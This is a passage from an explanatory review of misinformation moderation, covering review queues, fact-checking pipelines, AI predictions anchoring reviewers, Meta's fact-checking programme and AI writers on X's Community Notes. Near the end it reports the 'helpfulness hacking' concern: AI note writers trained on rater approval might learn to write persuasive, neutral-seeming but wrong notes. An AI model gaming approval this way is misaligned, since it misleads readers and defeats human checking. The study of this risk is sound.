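Kim and colleagues assume that verdicts are immediate, though they note that their model could include a delay. The algorithm partly determines how long that delay is, since each post it sends for review makes the others wait longer. Lykouris and Weng include this effect in their model of moderation. Their algorithm sends a post to reviewers only if the expected harm from leaving it to the classifier is greater than the estimated harm from lengthening the queue, so it sends fewer posts when reviewers are busy. It also reserves one priority place for a post of a type that the classifier can't yet judge well.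 That post may not be the most urgent, but the classifier learns only from posts that people review, so without the label it would keep making mistakes on similar posts. Like the others, Lykouris and Weng still assume that reviewers see a post's true harm.

### When nobody knows how far a post will spread

Detective needs an estimate of how many more people will see each post. In the simulation, Tschiatschek and colleagues calculated this by running the same model of spreading that generated the data, so their forecasts were based on the correct model. Platforms have to predict reach from early views, shares and other signals. *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (2020) describes a method that did about as well on Facebook posts as models trained separately for each forecasting period, though its predictions are still estimates.

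*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even correct averages can lead to poor decisions. It compares ways of ordering a review queue for rule-breaking content in general. One ranks posts by the probability of a violation times predicted remaining views, as Detective does. Another uses the probability times recent views, which is close to Curb's approach.

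In their example, reviewers can check one post per period. Each period brings one new text post and one new video, and all posts are equally likely to break the rules. The text post will get two views in each of five periods. The video will get three views in its first period, and is then equally likely to get no more views or to get six in each of the next four periods. The new video has more immediate views than the text post (3 against 2) and more expected views in total (15 against 10), so both methods always review the video.

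Half of those reviews are nearly wasted, because the video was about to stop spreading anyway. Reviewers do better to wait one period, review a video only if it starts to spread widely, and use the time saved to check text posts. This reduces the average number of views they fail to prevent from 10 per period to 8. Waiting helps here because the platform learns how far the post will spread, not because of anything to do with flags.

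Gocmen and colleagues turn this into a practical rule by capping the forecast of future views, so that a small chance of enormous reach doesn't push a post to the front too soon. They tested it on the daily views of 14,041 YouTube videos, assigning each video a random probability of violating content policy. The capped rule led to at least 3.6% fewer views of violating content than the existing methods, or matched their results with 11% to 20% less reviewer time. A version that knew the videos' actual future views did much better, so uncertainty about reach still limits how well the rule works. Two of the researchers work for Meta, which sponsored the work.

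Waiting is a poor choice for a rumour about drinking water. Someone who stops drinking safe water, or keeps drinking contaminated water, may come to harm within hours, but these models count every view equally.

### When users change or have no record

Detective gives old and new behaviour the same weight. Suppose a user has flagged 45 of the 50 false posts they saw, then ignores the next ten because they are about a politician the user wants to protect. The record is now 45 out of 60, so the platform still estimates that this user flags 75% of false posts. An attacker could deliberately build a good record before exploiting it. Giving more weight to recent verdicts would reveal such changes sooner, but it would leave less evidence about everyone else.

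A flagger's reliability can also depend on the subject. A water engineer may judge the Lowfield post very well and claims about vaccines poorly, but Detective gives each person one pair of numbers for all subjects. Estimating reliability separately for each subject would take many more verdicts.

Even one pair may be too much to estimate for most people, because a user's record grows only when experts check something the user has seen. In the 2020 data from Facebook, most American reports were about different posts. Freeman's study of fake accounts on LinkedIn, which Tschiatschek and colleagues cite, found only a small number of users whose reports stayed accurate over time. Weighting may still be worthwhile if those few people flag a lot. For everyone else, Detective relies mostly on the starting assumption it makes about all users.

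## Expert review with machine help, and how verdicts return to the classifier

Detective and Curb treat every post separately, so experts may have to check the same rumour many times. Reviewers can save work by checking a claim once and then deciding which posts make it. In *Human-in-the-loop Evaluation for Early Misinformation Detection*, Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested a system that works this way on tweets about COVID-19 treatments.

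### A pipeline for finding false COVID-19 cures

The system has four steps:

1. A language model reads each tweet and answers the question "What is the mentioned COVID-19 cure?"
2. A second model decides whether the author supports the treatment, rejects it or takes no position. It learned this from tweets that crowd workers had labelled.
3. The system keeps the supporting tweets, discards treatments on a list of approved ones, groups similar wordings and ranks the remaining treatments by how suddenly they have become popular.
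4. Reviewers check the top-ranked treatments. If one is a false cure, they read the tweets that support it and decide which ones break Twitter's rules.

The researchers ranked treatments using Fisher's exact test rather than the number of mentions, which would have kept long-running favourites such as chloroquine near the top. The test gives the probability that so many of a treatment's mentions would fall on one day by chance. Suppose 20 of 100,000 tweets recommend a treatment, and 1,000 of the 100,000 are from today. We would expect 0.2 of the 20 recommendations to be from today by chance. If six are from today, the probability is about 1 in 30 million, well below the cut-off of roughly 1 in 870,000 for the system's top 300.

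The researchers ran the system on 1.9 million tweets that mentioned a treatment to find new trends between April 2020 and May 2022. Two annotators, acting as moderators, checked the top 300 treatments and found 40 false cures. They then scored a sample of 361 supporting tweets from 1 (clearly within Twitter's policy) to 5 (clearly breaking it).

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Relevance: top-ranked treatments that were false cures | 60% of the top 5, 18% of the top 50, 14% of the top 100 |
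| Timeliness: false cures found no later than the first news article debunking them | 50% |
| Accuracy: sampled tweets that scored 4 or 5 | 65% |
| Volume: rule-breaking tweets found per hour of human work | About 124 |

Each treatment took the annotators an average of 89.7 seconds to check, so the 300 treatments took 7.5 hours, or about 11 minutes for each false cure found. Each tweet took 16.1 seconds. The researchers estimated that reading all 10,246 tweets that supported the 40 false cures would take another 45.8 hours and turn up 6,618 violations. Across both stages, that comes to 29 seconds of human time per violation.

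A moderator in April 2020 would have been slower than the annotators, who worked with hindsight. They counted a treatment as a false cure only if they could find an article from a reputable news source that said it was one. For about half of the cures, no such article existed when the system first flagged them, so a moderator would have had to investigate the treatment instead of looking it up. The rule also excludes any false cure that journalists never wrote about.

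Mendes and colleagues report a median lead of 21 days over the news. This median probably covers only the cures that the system found early, because the median for all the cures would be close to zero if half of them had no lead.

The annotators agreed much more about treatments (Cohen's kappa of 0.87) than about whether a tweet broke Twitter's COVID-19 policy (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54). Twitter stopped enforcing that policy in November 2022.

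### Why reviewers see so many false alarms

Of the 300 treatments the annotators checked, 260 did not count as false cures. Reviewers can expect a similar result whenever misinformation is rare, even if the classifier is good. If 100 of 10,000 posts are misinformation, a classifier that catches 90% of them but wrongly marks 5% of the other posts will flag 90 posts correctly and 495 wrongly.

| | Sent for review | Not sent | Total |
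|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other posts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The classifier labels about 95% of all posts correctly, but only 90 of the 585 it sends for review are misinformation, a precision of about 15%. The other 495 are false alarms. Posts that aren't misinformation outnumber those that are by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more false alarms than correct flags.

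Catching the last ten false posts would raise precision to only 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%, because reviewers would see 99 false alarms instead of 495. Developers can reduce false alarms by sending reviewers only posts with higher scores, but the classifier will miss more misinformation.

False alarms take up a lot of experts' time if they investigate them properly. The fact-checkers in Allen and colleagues' experiment spent up to half an hour on each article. At half an hour each, 585 posts would take more than 290 hours, nearly 250 of them spent on false alarms. The imbalance also makes it hard to tell whether reviewers are doing well. Someone who approved every post without reading it would be right 85% of the time, so a platform needs to measure separately how often reviewers catch misinformation.

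### Dividing the work between model, crowd and expert

A platform can reduce experts' workload by adding a cheaper check before expert review. La Barbera, Roitero and Mizzaro proposed a framework in 2023 that uses crowd workers for this. They argued that automatic methods were not yet good enough to work unsupervised and that experts alone could not keep up with the volume. Theirs is a position paper, so it does not show how much work this would save.

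As a rough illustration, suppose a crowd checks the 585 posts from the example above and judges 80% of both the true and the false ones correctly. It sends experts 72 of the 90 false posts and 99 of the 495 others, so 42% of the 171 posts they receive are misinformation. The experts' workload falls by 71%, but the crowd has dismissed 18 false posts that they might have caught. With ten workers on each post, the platform also has to pay for 5,850 ratings.

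Routing by confidence could avoid some of that cost. A platform might accept the classifier's answer when its confidence is very high, send uncertain posts to a crowd, and call in an expert only if the crowd is unsure. The Lowfield post, with a score of 0.8, would go to the crowd, and then to a fact-checker if the workers were divided.

This only works if more confident judgments tend to be more accurate. Qu and others investigated whether they are, for both crowds and models (cited in Zeng, La Barbera and colleagues, 2024, *Combining Large Language Models and Crowdsourcing for Hybrid Human-AI Misinformation Detection*). Workers' confidence can be misleading, as it was in two of the earlier crowd experiments. A classifier's confidence is more useful if it is well calibrated, but even then the classifier's most confident mistakes never reach a person.

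Zeng and colleagues instead combined votes from models and workers. They used the ten ratings that La Barbera and colleagues had collected for each of 120 PolitiFact statements in their 2024 crowd experiment. They added predictions from three language models trained on other PolitiFact statements, then compared seven ways of combining the ratings and predictions. The most elaborate, called Meta Vote, forms every possible subgroup of two or more voters, works out each subgroup's decisions and takes the majority.

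| Who decided | Correct out of 120, true or false | Correct out of 120, six levels |
|---|---|---|
| Models, majority vote | 84 | 39 |
| Workers, majority vote | 98 | 51 |
| Models and workers, majority vote | 95 | 49 |
| Models and workers, median rating | 95 | 53 |
| Models and workers, Meta Vote | 105 | 48 |

On the true-or-false task, Meta Vote judged 105 of the 120 statements correctly (87.5%), compared with 82% for the crowd and 70% for the models. The other six combinations all did worse than the crowd alone. Because the researchers compared all seven on the same 120 statements, Meta Vote's lead of seven statements over the crowd may be partly luck. On the six-level scale, Meta Vote did worse than the crowd, and the best combination got only two more statements right than the crowd did.

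The models and the crowd made different mistakes, which is a good reason to combine them. The models were better at the middle levels of PolitiFact's scale, while the crowd was better at recognising the truest and most false statements. But these were small models of an older type that judged statements without looking for evidence, whereas the crowd workers had searched the web. A current model that can also search might add more to the vote, or make the crowd unnecessary for some statements.

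*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the work by task instead, letting language models write notes but leaving the rating to people.

### How a model's answer sways people

Zeng and colleagues could combine votes because the workers had not seen the models' answers. Reviewers often see a classifier's prediction before deciding for themselves, and an experiment on lay readers suggests how much this could affect them.

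In *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* (2025), Lu, Li and colleagues asked American crowd workers to judge whether health headlines were real or fake. The workers saw earlier participants' answers and the judgement of a supposed health expert. The researchers had invented the expert's answers and made half of them wrong. Some workers also saw an AI prediction.

In the first two experiments, the prediction was always right and made workers more accurate. It helped most when it contradicted the expert, whether or not workers believed the expert's qualifications had been verified.

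The third experiment used two real AI models, one right 80% of the time and the other 55%. The better model improved workers' accuracy slightly overall, but the weaker one did not. Workers could not tell correct predictions from wrong ones, so both models helped them when right and misled them when wrong. For the better model, the harm from a wrong prediction (0.41 standard deviations) was larger than the benefit from a right one (0.23).

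According to the regression that Lu and colleagues fitted to these results, if the expert is right half the time, a worker judges about 56% of headlines correctly without AI, 70% with a correct prediction and 31% with a wrong one. By these figures, the AI has to be right nearly two-thirds of the time to avoid making workers less accurate. The 31% may be partly due to harder headlines, which models tend to get wrong. However, wrong predictions also reduced accuracy when the researchers compared workers on the same headlines.

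The AI's prediction influenced workers more than the expert's judgement did. Professional reviewers might not defer to it as much. The headlines were difficult enough that people in a pilot study did little better than guessing, and a fact-checker who rings the water company has much better evidence than a score. The result applies more to moderators and crowd workers who have only seconds for each post.

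### How labels can repeat a classifier's errors

When a classifier's answer sways a reviewer into a mistake, that mistake can also become training data. Suppose a classifier labels 100 posts and gets 20 wrong. Reviewers who did not see its answers and made no mistakes would measure its accuracy as 80%. If seeing the answers leads reviewers to accept half of the errors, they will measure it as 90%. The ten wrong labels they accepted will also enter the next training set as human-approved, and the next classifier will be trained on them as if they were correct.

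Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found this kind of inflation in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. The workers labeled excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy or housing. Those who saw a language model's suggested labels often adopted them, which changed the overall mix of labels. The model scored significantly higher when the researchers tested it against these workers' labels.

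The suggestions made workers feel more confident but did not make them faster. Labelling an excerpt from the New York conversations took an average of 54 seconds without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, although some of that time went on rating how helpful the suggestions were. Choosing themes is more subjective than checking facts, so suggestions may affect misinformation labels less when there is clear evidence. The effect could still be large for borderline cases, such as posts that are technically true but misleading.

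Replacing the human reviewer with a second model does not solve the problem. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Duricic, 2026) tested eight language models and found that earlier scores swayed most of them. In an experiment on business data, an earlier wrong label blocked 48% of the corrections that models would otherwise have made and turned 10% of their correct judgements into wrong ones. Telling the models to ignore the earlier label improved accuracy in that experiment, but neither this warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the overall anchoring effect.

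As a simple precaution, platforms can hide the model's prediction until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. If suggestions do not save time, as Schroeder and colleagues found, hiding them will not slow reviewers much. Platforms could still show reviewers evidence that a model has gathered, though a one-sided selection could influence them too. They should also record whether the reviewer saw the prediction before judging, so that developers can keep labels made after seeing it out of test data.

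### What nobody reviews

Even perfect reviewers can only label the posts they receive. Platforms mostly send them posts that users have flagged, that are spreading fast or that a classifier has already marked as likely false. This is called selective labelling, and it means the next classifier is trained on a sample that doesn't represent posts as a whole.

In the earlier example, reviewers see 585 posts and correctly identify all 90 false ones. The ten false posts that the classifier missed are among the 9,415 that nobody checked. A developer who looks only at reviewed posts would conclude that the classifier missed no false posts, although its true recall is 90%. If the developer also treats unreviewed posts as harmless for training, those ten become harmless examples in the training data. If they are all memes that hint at a hoax without stating it, the next classifier will be even less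 likely to send such memes for review.

Published datasets can be similarly unbalanced. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, a 2024 survey, lists two expert-labelled collections in which nearly everything is false, FakeCovid (about 94%) and ESOC Covid-19 (over 99%).

Mendes and colleagues criticise the related habit of starting from claims that fact-checkers have already debunked and then searching for posts that repeat them. A classifier can do well on posts collected this way even if it can't find rumours that nobody has debunked yet.

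### Random audits

Platforms can look for missed posts by having reviewers check a random sample, regardless of the classifier's score. If reviewers check one in ten of the 9,415 posts that the classifier didn't send them, each post in the sample represents ten. Finding one false post suggests that the classifier missed ten, which gives the correct recall of 90%.

However, the estimate is very uncertain when the sample contains so few false posts. About a third of the time, reviewers would find no missed posts and estimate recall at 100%. If they found two, the estimate would be 82%. With a million posts and the same error rates, a one-in-ten audit would find about 100 missed posts, and the estimate would vary much less. But reviewers would have to read about 94,000 posts, which would take more than 400 hours even at the 16 seconds per tweet that Mendes and colleagues' annotators spent.

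Developers can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling some posts more heavily. For example, reviewers might check one in five posts that scored just below the threshold and one in 100 of the rest, with each reviewed post counting as five or 100 in the estimate. Every post must have some chance of selection, or the audit will have blind spots too. A platform that cares more about exposure than about the number of false posts can sample views instead, so that widely seen posts are more likely to be selected.

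Reviewers' mistakes matter more in an audit than in the ordinary queue. If they wrongly call 1% of accurate posts false, an audit of 941 posts would produce about nine mistaken verdicts of "false" for every correct one. A second reviewer should therefore check each post judged false without knowing the first verdict. Mixing audit posts into the normal queue also helps, because reviewers who know a post comes from a random sample may assume it is harmless.

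Audits also improve training data by supplying ordinary posts, as well as kinds of misinformation that the classifier has never caught. Lykouris and Weng give priority to unfamiliar types of post for a similar purpose, but a random sample can reveal types that nobody knew to look for.

### Meta's fact-checking programme

Meta's third-party fact-checking programme connected classifiers and experts on a large scale. It began in December 2016, with PolitiFact among the first partners, according to Poynter (2025). Michigan Public (2025) reported that Meta was funding more than 90 fact-checking organisations by January 2025.

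That month, Meta announced it would end the programme in the United States, where it had ten partners. According to PolitiFact, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. The American programme closed in April 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said there would be "no new fact checks and no fact checkers", according to The Blaze's *Meta officially ending 'fact-checking'*. Meta also removed the penalties attached to fact-checks and began publishing Community Notes instead.

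The programme continues elsewhere, but its future is uncertain. XYZ's *Meta's fact-checking U-turn* reported that Meta confirmed it still worked with the fact-checkers Demagog and AFP Polska in Poland, but would not say how long their agreements would last. *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an agreement the two companies made in August 2026, under pressure from the European Union, to fact-check misinformation about the border at Ceuta, a Spanish city in North Africa. A surge of people there in July had left nearly 100 dead.

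Meta is testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Loupia (2026), in *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*, reports that the public cannot see the notes during the test and that fact-checkers are still working there. LatamChequea, a network of 47 fact-checking organisations, and Meta's oversight board have both asked the company to keep the fact-checkers.

Meta says that notes in the United States now appear on twice as many posts a day as fact-checks did. It reported more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 published notes by September 2026. Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that this is only about one note for every 28 contributors.

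The notes also cover different posts from those fact-checkers review. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked at Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had a note, compared with 20.5% of the posts AFP had checked on X. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's and needs time.

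AFP's choices are not a random sample of misinformation either, so the 3.0% does not measure how much of it the notes miss overall. Contributors may be correcting false posts that AFP never looked at. They can also write about politicians, whose speech Meta had told fact-checkers not to rate. After the midterm elections in November 2026, the first nationwide vote since the change, *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that notes appeared on politicians' posts, though some were not fact-checks. A classifier trained on these notes would therefore learn from a different selection of posts than one trained on fact-checkers' verdicts, and a note would not always mean the post was false.

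## Community Notes: lay raters, AI writers and models trained on ratings

Meta modelled its notes on Community Notes, which X (then Twitter) began testing in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. An algorithm publishes the notes that contributors who usually disagree with each other find helpful, and no fact-checker gives a verdict at any stage. X releases the notes and ratings as open data, so researchers know far more about notes than about flags. AI models trained on the ratings now also choose posts, write notes and delete weak ones.

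### From a request to a published note

Someone who doubts the Lowfield post can ask for a note on it. X's rules from 2024 let accounts with a verified phone number make five requests a day at first, then raised or lowered the limit depending on whether their requests led to helpful notes. If enough people ask, X alerts its top writers. Only 3.5% of active human writers had top-writer status in June 2026.

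*Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* reports that requests prompt top contributors to act sooner. But in *Request a Note*, a study of 98,685 requested posts, requests had led to notes from top contributors on only 12%. Users requested notes more often on posts by Democrats, while contributors wrote them more often on posts by Republicans.

Contributors can write notes on any post, whether or not anyone has requested one. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), joining requires a verified phone number, six months of activity on X and a clean record. X's developer documentation limits a note to 280 characters and requires a link to a source. Someone who recognises the Lowfield photograph might write that it was taken in another town three years ago, and link to the original.

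Other contributors then rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the algorithm counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. Every note starts with the status "needs more ratings". The algorithm can change this to "currently rated helpful", which makes the note visible to everybody under the post, or to "currently rated not helpful", which means raters have rejected it. About one note in ten is published, and most of the others keep the status "needs more ratings".

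### How the algorithm scores a note

With a simple average, whichever political side had more raters could decide which notes appear. The algorithm that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, developed at Twitter instead predicts each rating from four parts:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The overall mean reflects how favourably people rate notes in general, and the rater intercept reflects how generous one person is compared with others. The algorithm estimates viewpoints from past ratings, so nobody has to state their politics. If a rater and a note have viewpoints with the same sign, their product is positive and the algorithm predicts a higher rating. The note intercept measures how helpful raters found the note after accounting for their generosity and viewpoints. This is the note's score, and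 it must be at least 0.40 for the note to be published.

The algorithm finds values that fit the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times heavier for intercepts than for viewpoints, so when either could explain a good rating, the algorithm mostly attributes it to viewpoint.

Suppose two notes on the Lowfield post each receive 20 "helpful" ratings and no others. All the raters give an average note 0.4, so each rating is 0.6 higher than expected. The first note's raters all have a viewpoint of 1, while the second note has ten raters at 1 and ten at −1. If the raters' own values stay fixed, today's penalties give these results:

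| Note | Note intercept | Note viewpoint | Predicted rating from a rater at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 raters from one side | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.4 + 0.09 + 0.47 = 0.96 |
| Ten raters from each side | 0.41 | 0 | 0.4 + 0.41 = 0.81 |

The first note might attack the water company in a way that only the company's critics like. Viewpoint explains nearly all of its ratings, so its score is far too low to pass. Both sides rate the second note well, so any viewpoint other than zero would improve the predictions for one side and worsen them for the other. The intercept therefore has to explain the good ratings, and the second note passes, although the two notes have the same average rating.

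Laprevotte describes the rules as of November 2026. The 0.40 threshold still applies, and the note's viewpoint score must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5. X briefly delays showing a successful note, and the note's status can change for two weeks after it is written. Since late 2025, X has also used a second scoring model to publish some notes with fewer ratings.

The penalty on the intercept also holds back notes with few ratings. It has the same effect as adding about nine raters who found the note no better than average. The second note would have scored 0.32 and stayed undecided with only ten of its 20 ratings, five from each side. Mild praise can even lower a score. If one more person from each side added a "somewhat helpful" rating to the original 20, the note's score would fall from 0.41 to 0.39, just below the threshold, even though both ratings would be slightly better than expected.

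Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw notes it had chosen were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", the reduction was 22%. In April 2022, the reduction for the new algorithm was 26%. The April figure is probably the better estimate, because the team had used the December survey to choose among algorithms. The surveys did not measure whether the notes were correct.

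### Stalled notes and organised voting

Many undecided notes are popular with the few people who rated them. Laprevotte rebuilt the main algorithm and found 529,847 undecided notes that failed only on their score. About a third would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

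Laprevotte proposes that X also publish any note whose support is at least as strong and broad as that of five notes already published. On X's data from November 2025 to August 2026, this would have added 35,945 notes, an increase of 39%. Raters whom X had asked to judge notes at random gave the additional notes 86% helpful ratings, compared with 91% for X's own selection.

The new rule would make it harder to suppress notes but easier to promote them. In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted under the current system, but only 5.6% with the new rule. Five accounts working together could get 4.0% of their chosen notes published under the current system, and 17.7% with the new rule.

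People already organise to suppress notes. Columbia Journalism Review reported that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note on one of the channel's posts on X. The note lost its "helpful" status about a day later. Requiring support from both sides makes it harder for one side to publish a note, but also lets one side block a note by withholding support.

### How AI writers find posts

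Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI programs that propose notes, but people still do all the rating. To qualify, a program must write 50 test notes that pass automatic checks that the links work and the language is not abusive or opinionated. The model that checks for opinion was trained on contributors' past ratings. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 later published notes for rating.

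According to Miller and colleagues, X offers posts to these programs in four feeds. It sorts posts by how many people have requested a note and by those people's requester helpfulness scores, which depend on how their earlier requests turned out. X also counts indirect signs of doubt, such as someone asking its chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true.

| Feed | Posts a day | Signal needed | Median age of posts | Share of posts with a published human note that the feed included |
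|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | Several requests | 10 hours | 24.3% |
| Large | 2,308 | Several requests | 10 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | 6,489 | One request | 9 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | 24,389 | One indirect sign | 3 hours | 73.4% |

The larger feeds contain newer posts, but fewer of those posts need a note. A single question to Grok about the Lowfield photograph could put the post in the XXL feed long before enough people requested a note to move it into a smaller feed.

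To use the larger feeds and write more notes, a program needs a good hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + undecided)

If 15 of a program's last 100 notes were rated helpful, 4 were rated not helpful and 81 were undecided, its hit rate is (15 − 4) / 100 = 11%. That normally allows it 80 notes a day. A hit rate of 10% allows 50, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. X's main calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, to avoid penalising programs for writing about obscure posts.

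The formula gives developers a strong reason to avoid rejected notes. If the program had deleted its four weakest notes before raters rejected them, the formula would still count those notes in the total but would no longer subtract them. The program's hit rate would rise to 15%, and its daily limit to 200.

### The models in X's own writer

The largest AI writer is X's own, called the Community Writer. It has to follow the same rules as outside programs. Its models learn from ratings at several stages:

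1. **Choosing posts.** One model predicts whether a post will earn a published note. It learned from past posts, using details such as views, replies, the author's history and the text.
2. **Writing.** Two versions of Grok search the web and X, then write a note or decline. X trained one of them on notes that people had found helpful.
3. **Rejecting drafts.** One model, also trained on past notes, predicts whether raters will find the draft helpful. Another compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. A third checks screenshots of the post and the sources, and a fourth decides whether a revised note improves on an earlier one enough to submit.
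4. **Deleting notes.** A simpler model checks each note's ratings every minute. It can delete a note after three ratings if it is very confident that the note will fail, and otherwise after five.

The screenshot check would be especially useful for the Lowfield post. If a draft claims that the photograph is from another town, the page it links to must contain that exact photograph. The programs can't phone the water company, so they would probably have to leave the question of contamination to someone else.

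Between June 2 and 29, 2026, the XXL feed supplied 682,889 posts, of which the first model kept 116,649. The writers drafted notes on 76,787 of them, and the rejecting models approved notes for 8,981. Raters found notes helpful on 946 of those posts.

### What the writer achieved in June 2026

In those four weeks, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of published ones, while using 22% of contributors' ratings. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time. Proposing notes sooner is useful because notes often come late. Laprevotte cites studies suggesting that about 80% of a post's engagement usually happens before its note appears.

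All six researchers who reported these results work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, so they are assessing their own product. The results show the system produces many notes per rating, but not that its notes are better written than those people write. The Community Writer chooses posts that are likely to earn a note and deletes weak notes before they use up more ratings. Human contributors can write about any post they like, including ones few people will see.

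AI's share of notes has grown quickly. Columbia Journalism Review reported in late 2025 that eight AI accounts were writing between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3%, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. Indicator described the people behind AI notes as a small group of hobbyists and researchers, but according to the June figures, X's own company controlled most of the AI output. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product and one of the six authors, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on X showed that people valued them.

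### Comparing AI and human notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested an AI note writer they had built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Both had earlier written a paper with X staff. From November 2025 to January 2026, their program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and they compared these notes with 1,332 human notes on the same group of posts.

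| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings: published | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| All ratings: rejected | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| All ratings: median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Only people who rated every note on a post: average score | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Only people who rated every note on a post: published | 2.40% | 1.89% |

In the raw figures, human notes were published more often than AI notes, but they also had more time to collect ratings. AI programs had to wait until enough users had questioned a post before writing a note, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The algorithm then held back the AI notes because they had fewer ratings.

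Li and Bakker adjusted for this in two ways. First, they kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, and recalculated the scores. The AI notes scored significantly higher, though the difference in publication could have been due to chance. This adjustment left so few ratings that few notes of either kind passed.

They also modelled all 108,169 individual ratings, taking raters' viewpoints into account. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre and left-leaning raters (with a viewpoint score of −0.5) rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. For right-leaning raters (0.5), the difference was only 0.01. People who rated both kinds of note on a post gave them the same rating 71% of the time.

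The adjusted results suggest the AI notes were at least as well received as human notes, with a modest advantage among most raters. They don't fully separate the effect of good writing from that of timing, because people may have learned something from the first note before rating the second. The models Li and Bakker used, Grok-4-fast and GPT-5-mini, are also no longer current.

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a larger study of 423,915 notes by the think tank R Street Institute, found that 18.0% of AI notes were published between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But the AI and human notes were on different posts. The human notes in Li and Bakker's test also succeeded about 18% of the time, so much of the gap probably reflects the kind of posts that AI programs can write about, since posts that attract requests also tend to attract raters.

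### What raters agree on and what is true

Raters decide which notes succeed, and several of the Community Writer's models learn to predict their ratings or produce notes they will approve. If raters on both sides make the same mistake, no fact-checker's verdict corrects the models. Li and colleagues, three of whom worked for X, warned in 2025 that AI could learn to write persuasive, seemingly neutral notes that were wrong, which they called "helpfulness hacking". They noted that more capable models could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim.

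The reasons raters gave in Li and Bakker's test show why this is a concern. People who rated a note less than fully helpful could say what was wrong with it. They called AI notes argumentative or biased less often than human notes (15.4% against 22.3%) and complained less about missing or unreliable sources, but they marked the two kinds incorrect about equally often (24.0% against 22.6%). The AI notes' advantage therefore came from tone and sourcing.

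Published notes have usually proved accurate when experts checked them. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were judged entirely accurate. Laprevotte cites another study in which notes agreed with fact-checkers far more often than they disagreed. Broad agreement therefore seems to select for accuracy, at least on subjects where good evidence is easy to find.

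Both studies predate AI writers, however, and vaccines are an unusually well-documented subject. Neither study can show whether notes stay accurate when a model trains on the ratings that decide which notes are published. Miller and colleagues measured publication, ratings, views and speed, but did not have experts check the AI notes. Li and Bakker found that their AI notes cited outlets with higher ratings for factual reporting than human notes did, which is somewhat reassuring, although a note can still misread a reliable article.

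An accurate note can also fail because one side dislikes it. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings, using data on political divisions in 13 countries. They concluded that the algorithm identifies the main political divide well, but leaves too many polarising posts without notes because it requires agreement across that divide.

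Training on ratings could make this gap larger. If a false claim about an election divides raters, its notes aren't published, and the model that chooses posts learns to skip similar claims. Miller and colleagues test that model by checking how many posts it keeps among those with published notes from other writers. But those notes needed the same cross-party agreement to be published, so the test would count skipping a false post that divided raters as correct.

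AI writers might partly offset this by wording notes more neutrally. R Street Institute found that 15.8% of AI notes on politics were published, compared with 5.7% of human ones. The AI and human notes were on different posts, so some of the gap may again come from differences between the posts. Either way, developers who train classifiers on notes shouldn't assume that posts are harmless just because they have no published note or haven't been reviewed.

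### Volunteers' time

AI programs can write far more notes than volunteers can rate. R Street Institute counted 1.72 million ratings of AI notes over seven months. Assuming 1.5 minutes per rating, that is about 43,100 hours of unpaid work. About 6,900 of those hours went to 277,282 ratings in which volunteers said the note wasn't needed, and some of these notes corrected jokes.

AI notes still used fewer ratings per published note, 304 compared with 908 for human notes. This measure has the same weakness as the publication rates, because the AI programs wrote about more promising posts. X's daily limits and the deletion model should also reduce wasted ratings, but they haven't ended the shortage of ratings. In June, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than the ten ratings effectively needed for publication.

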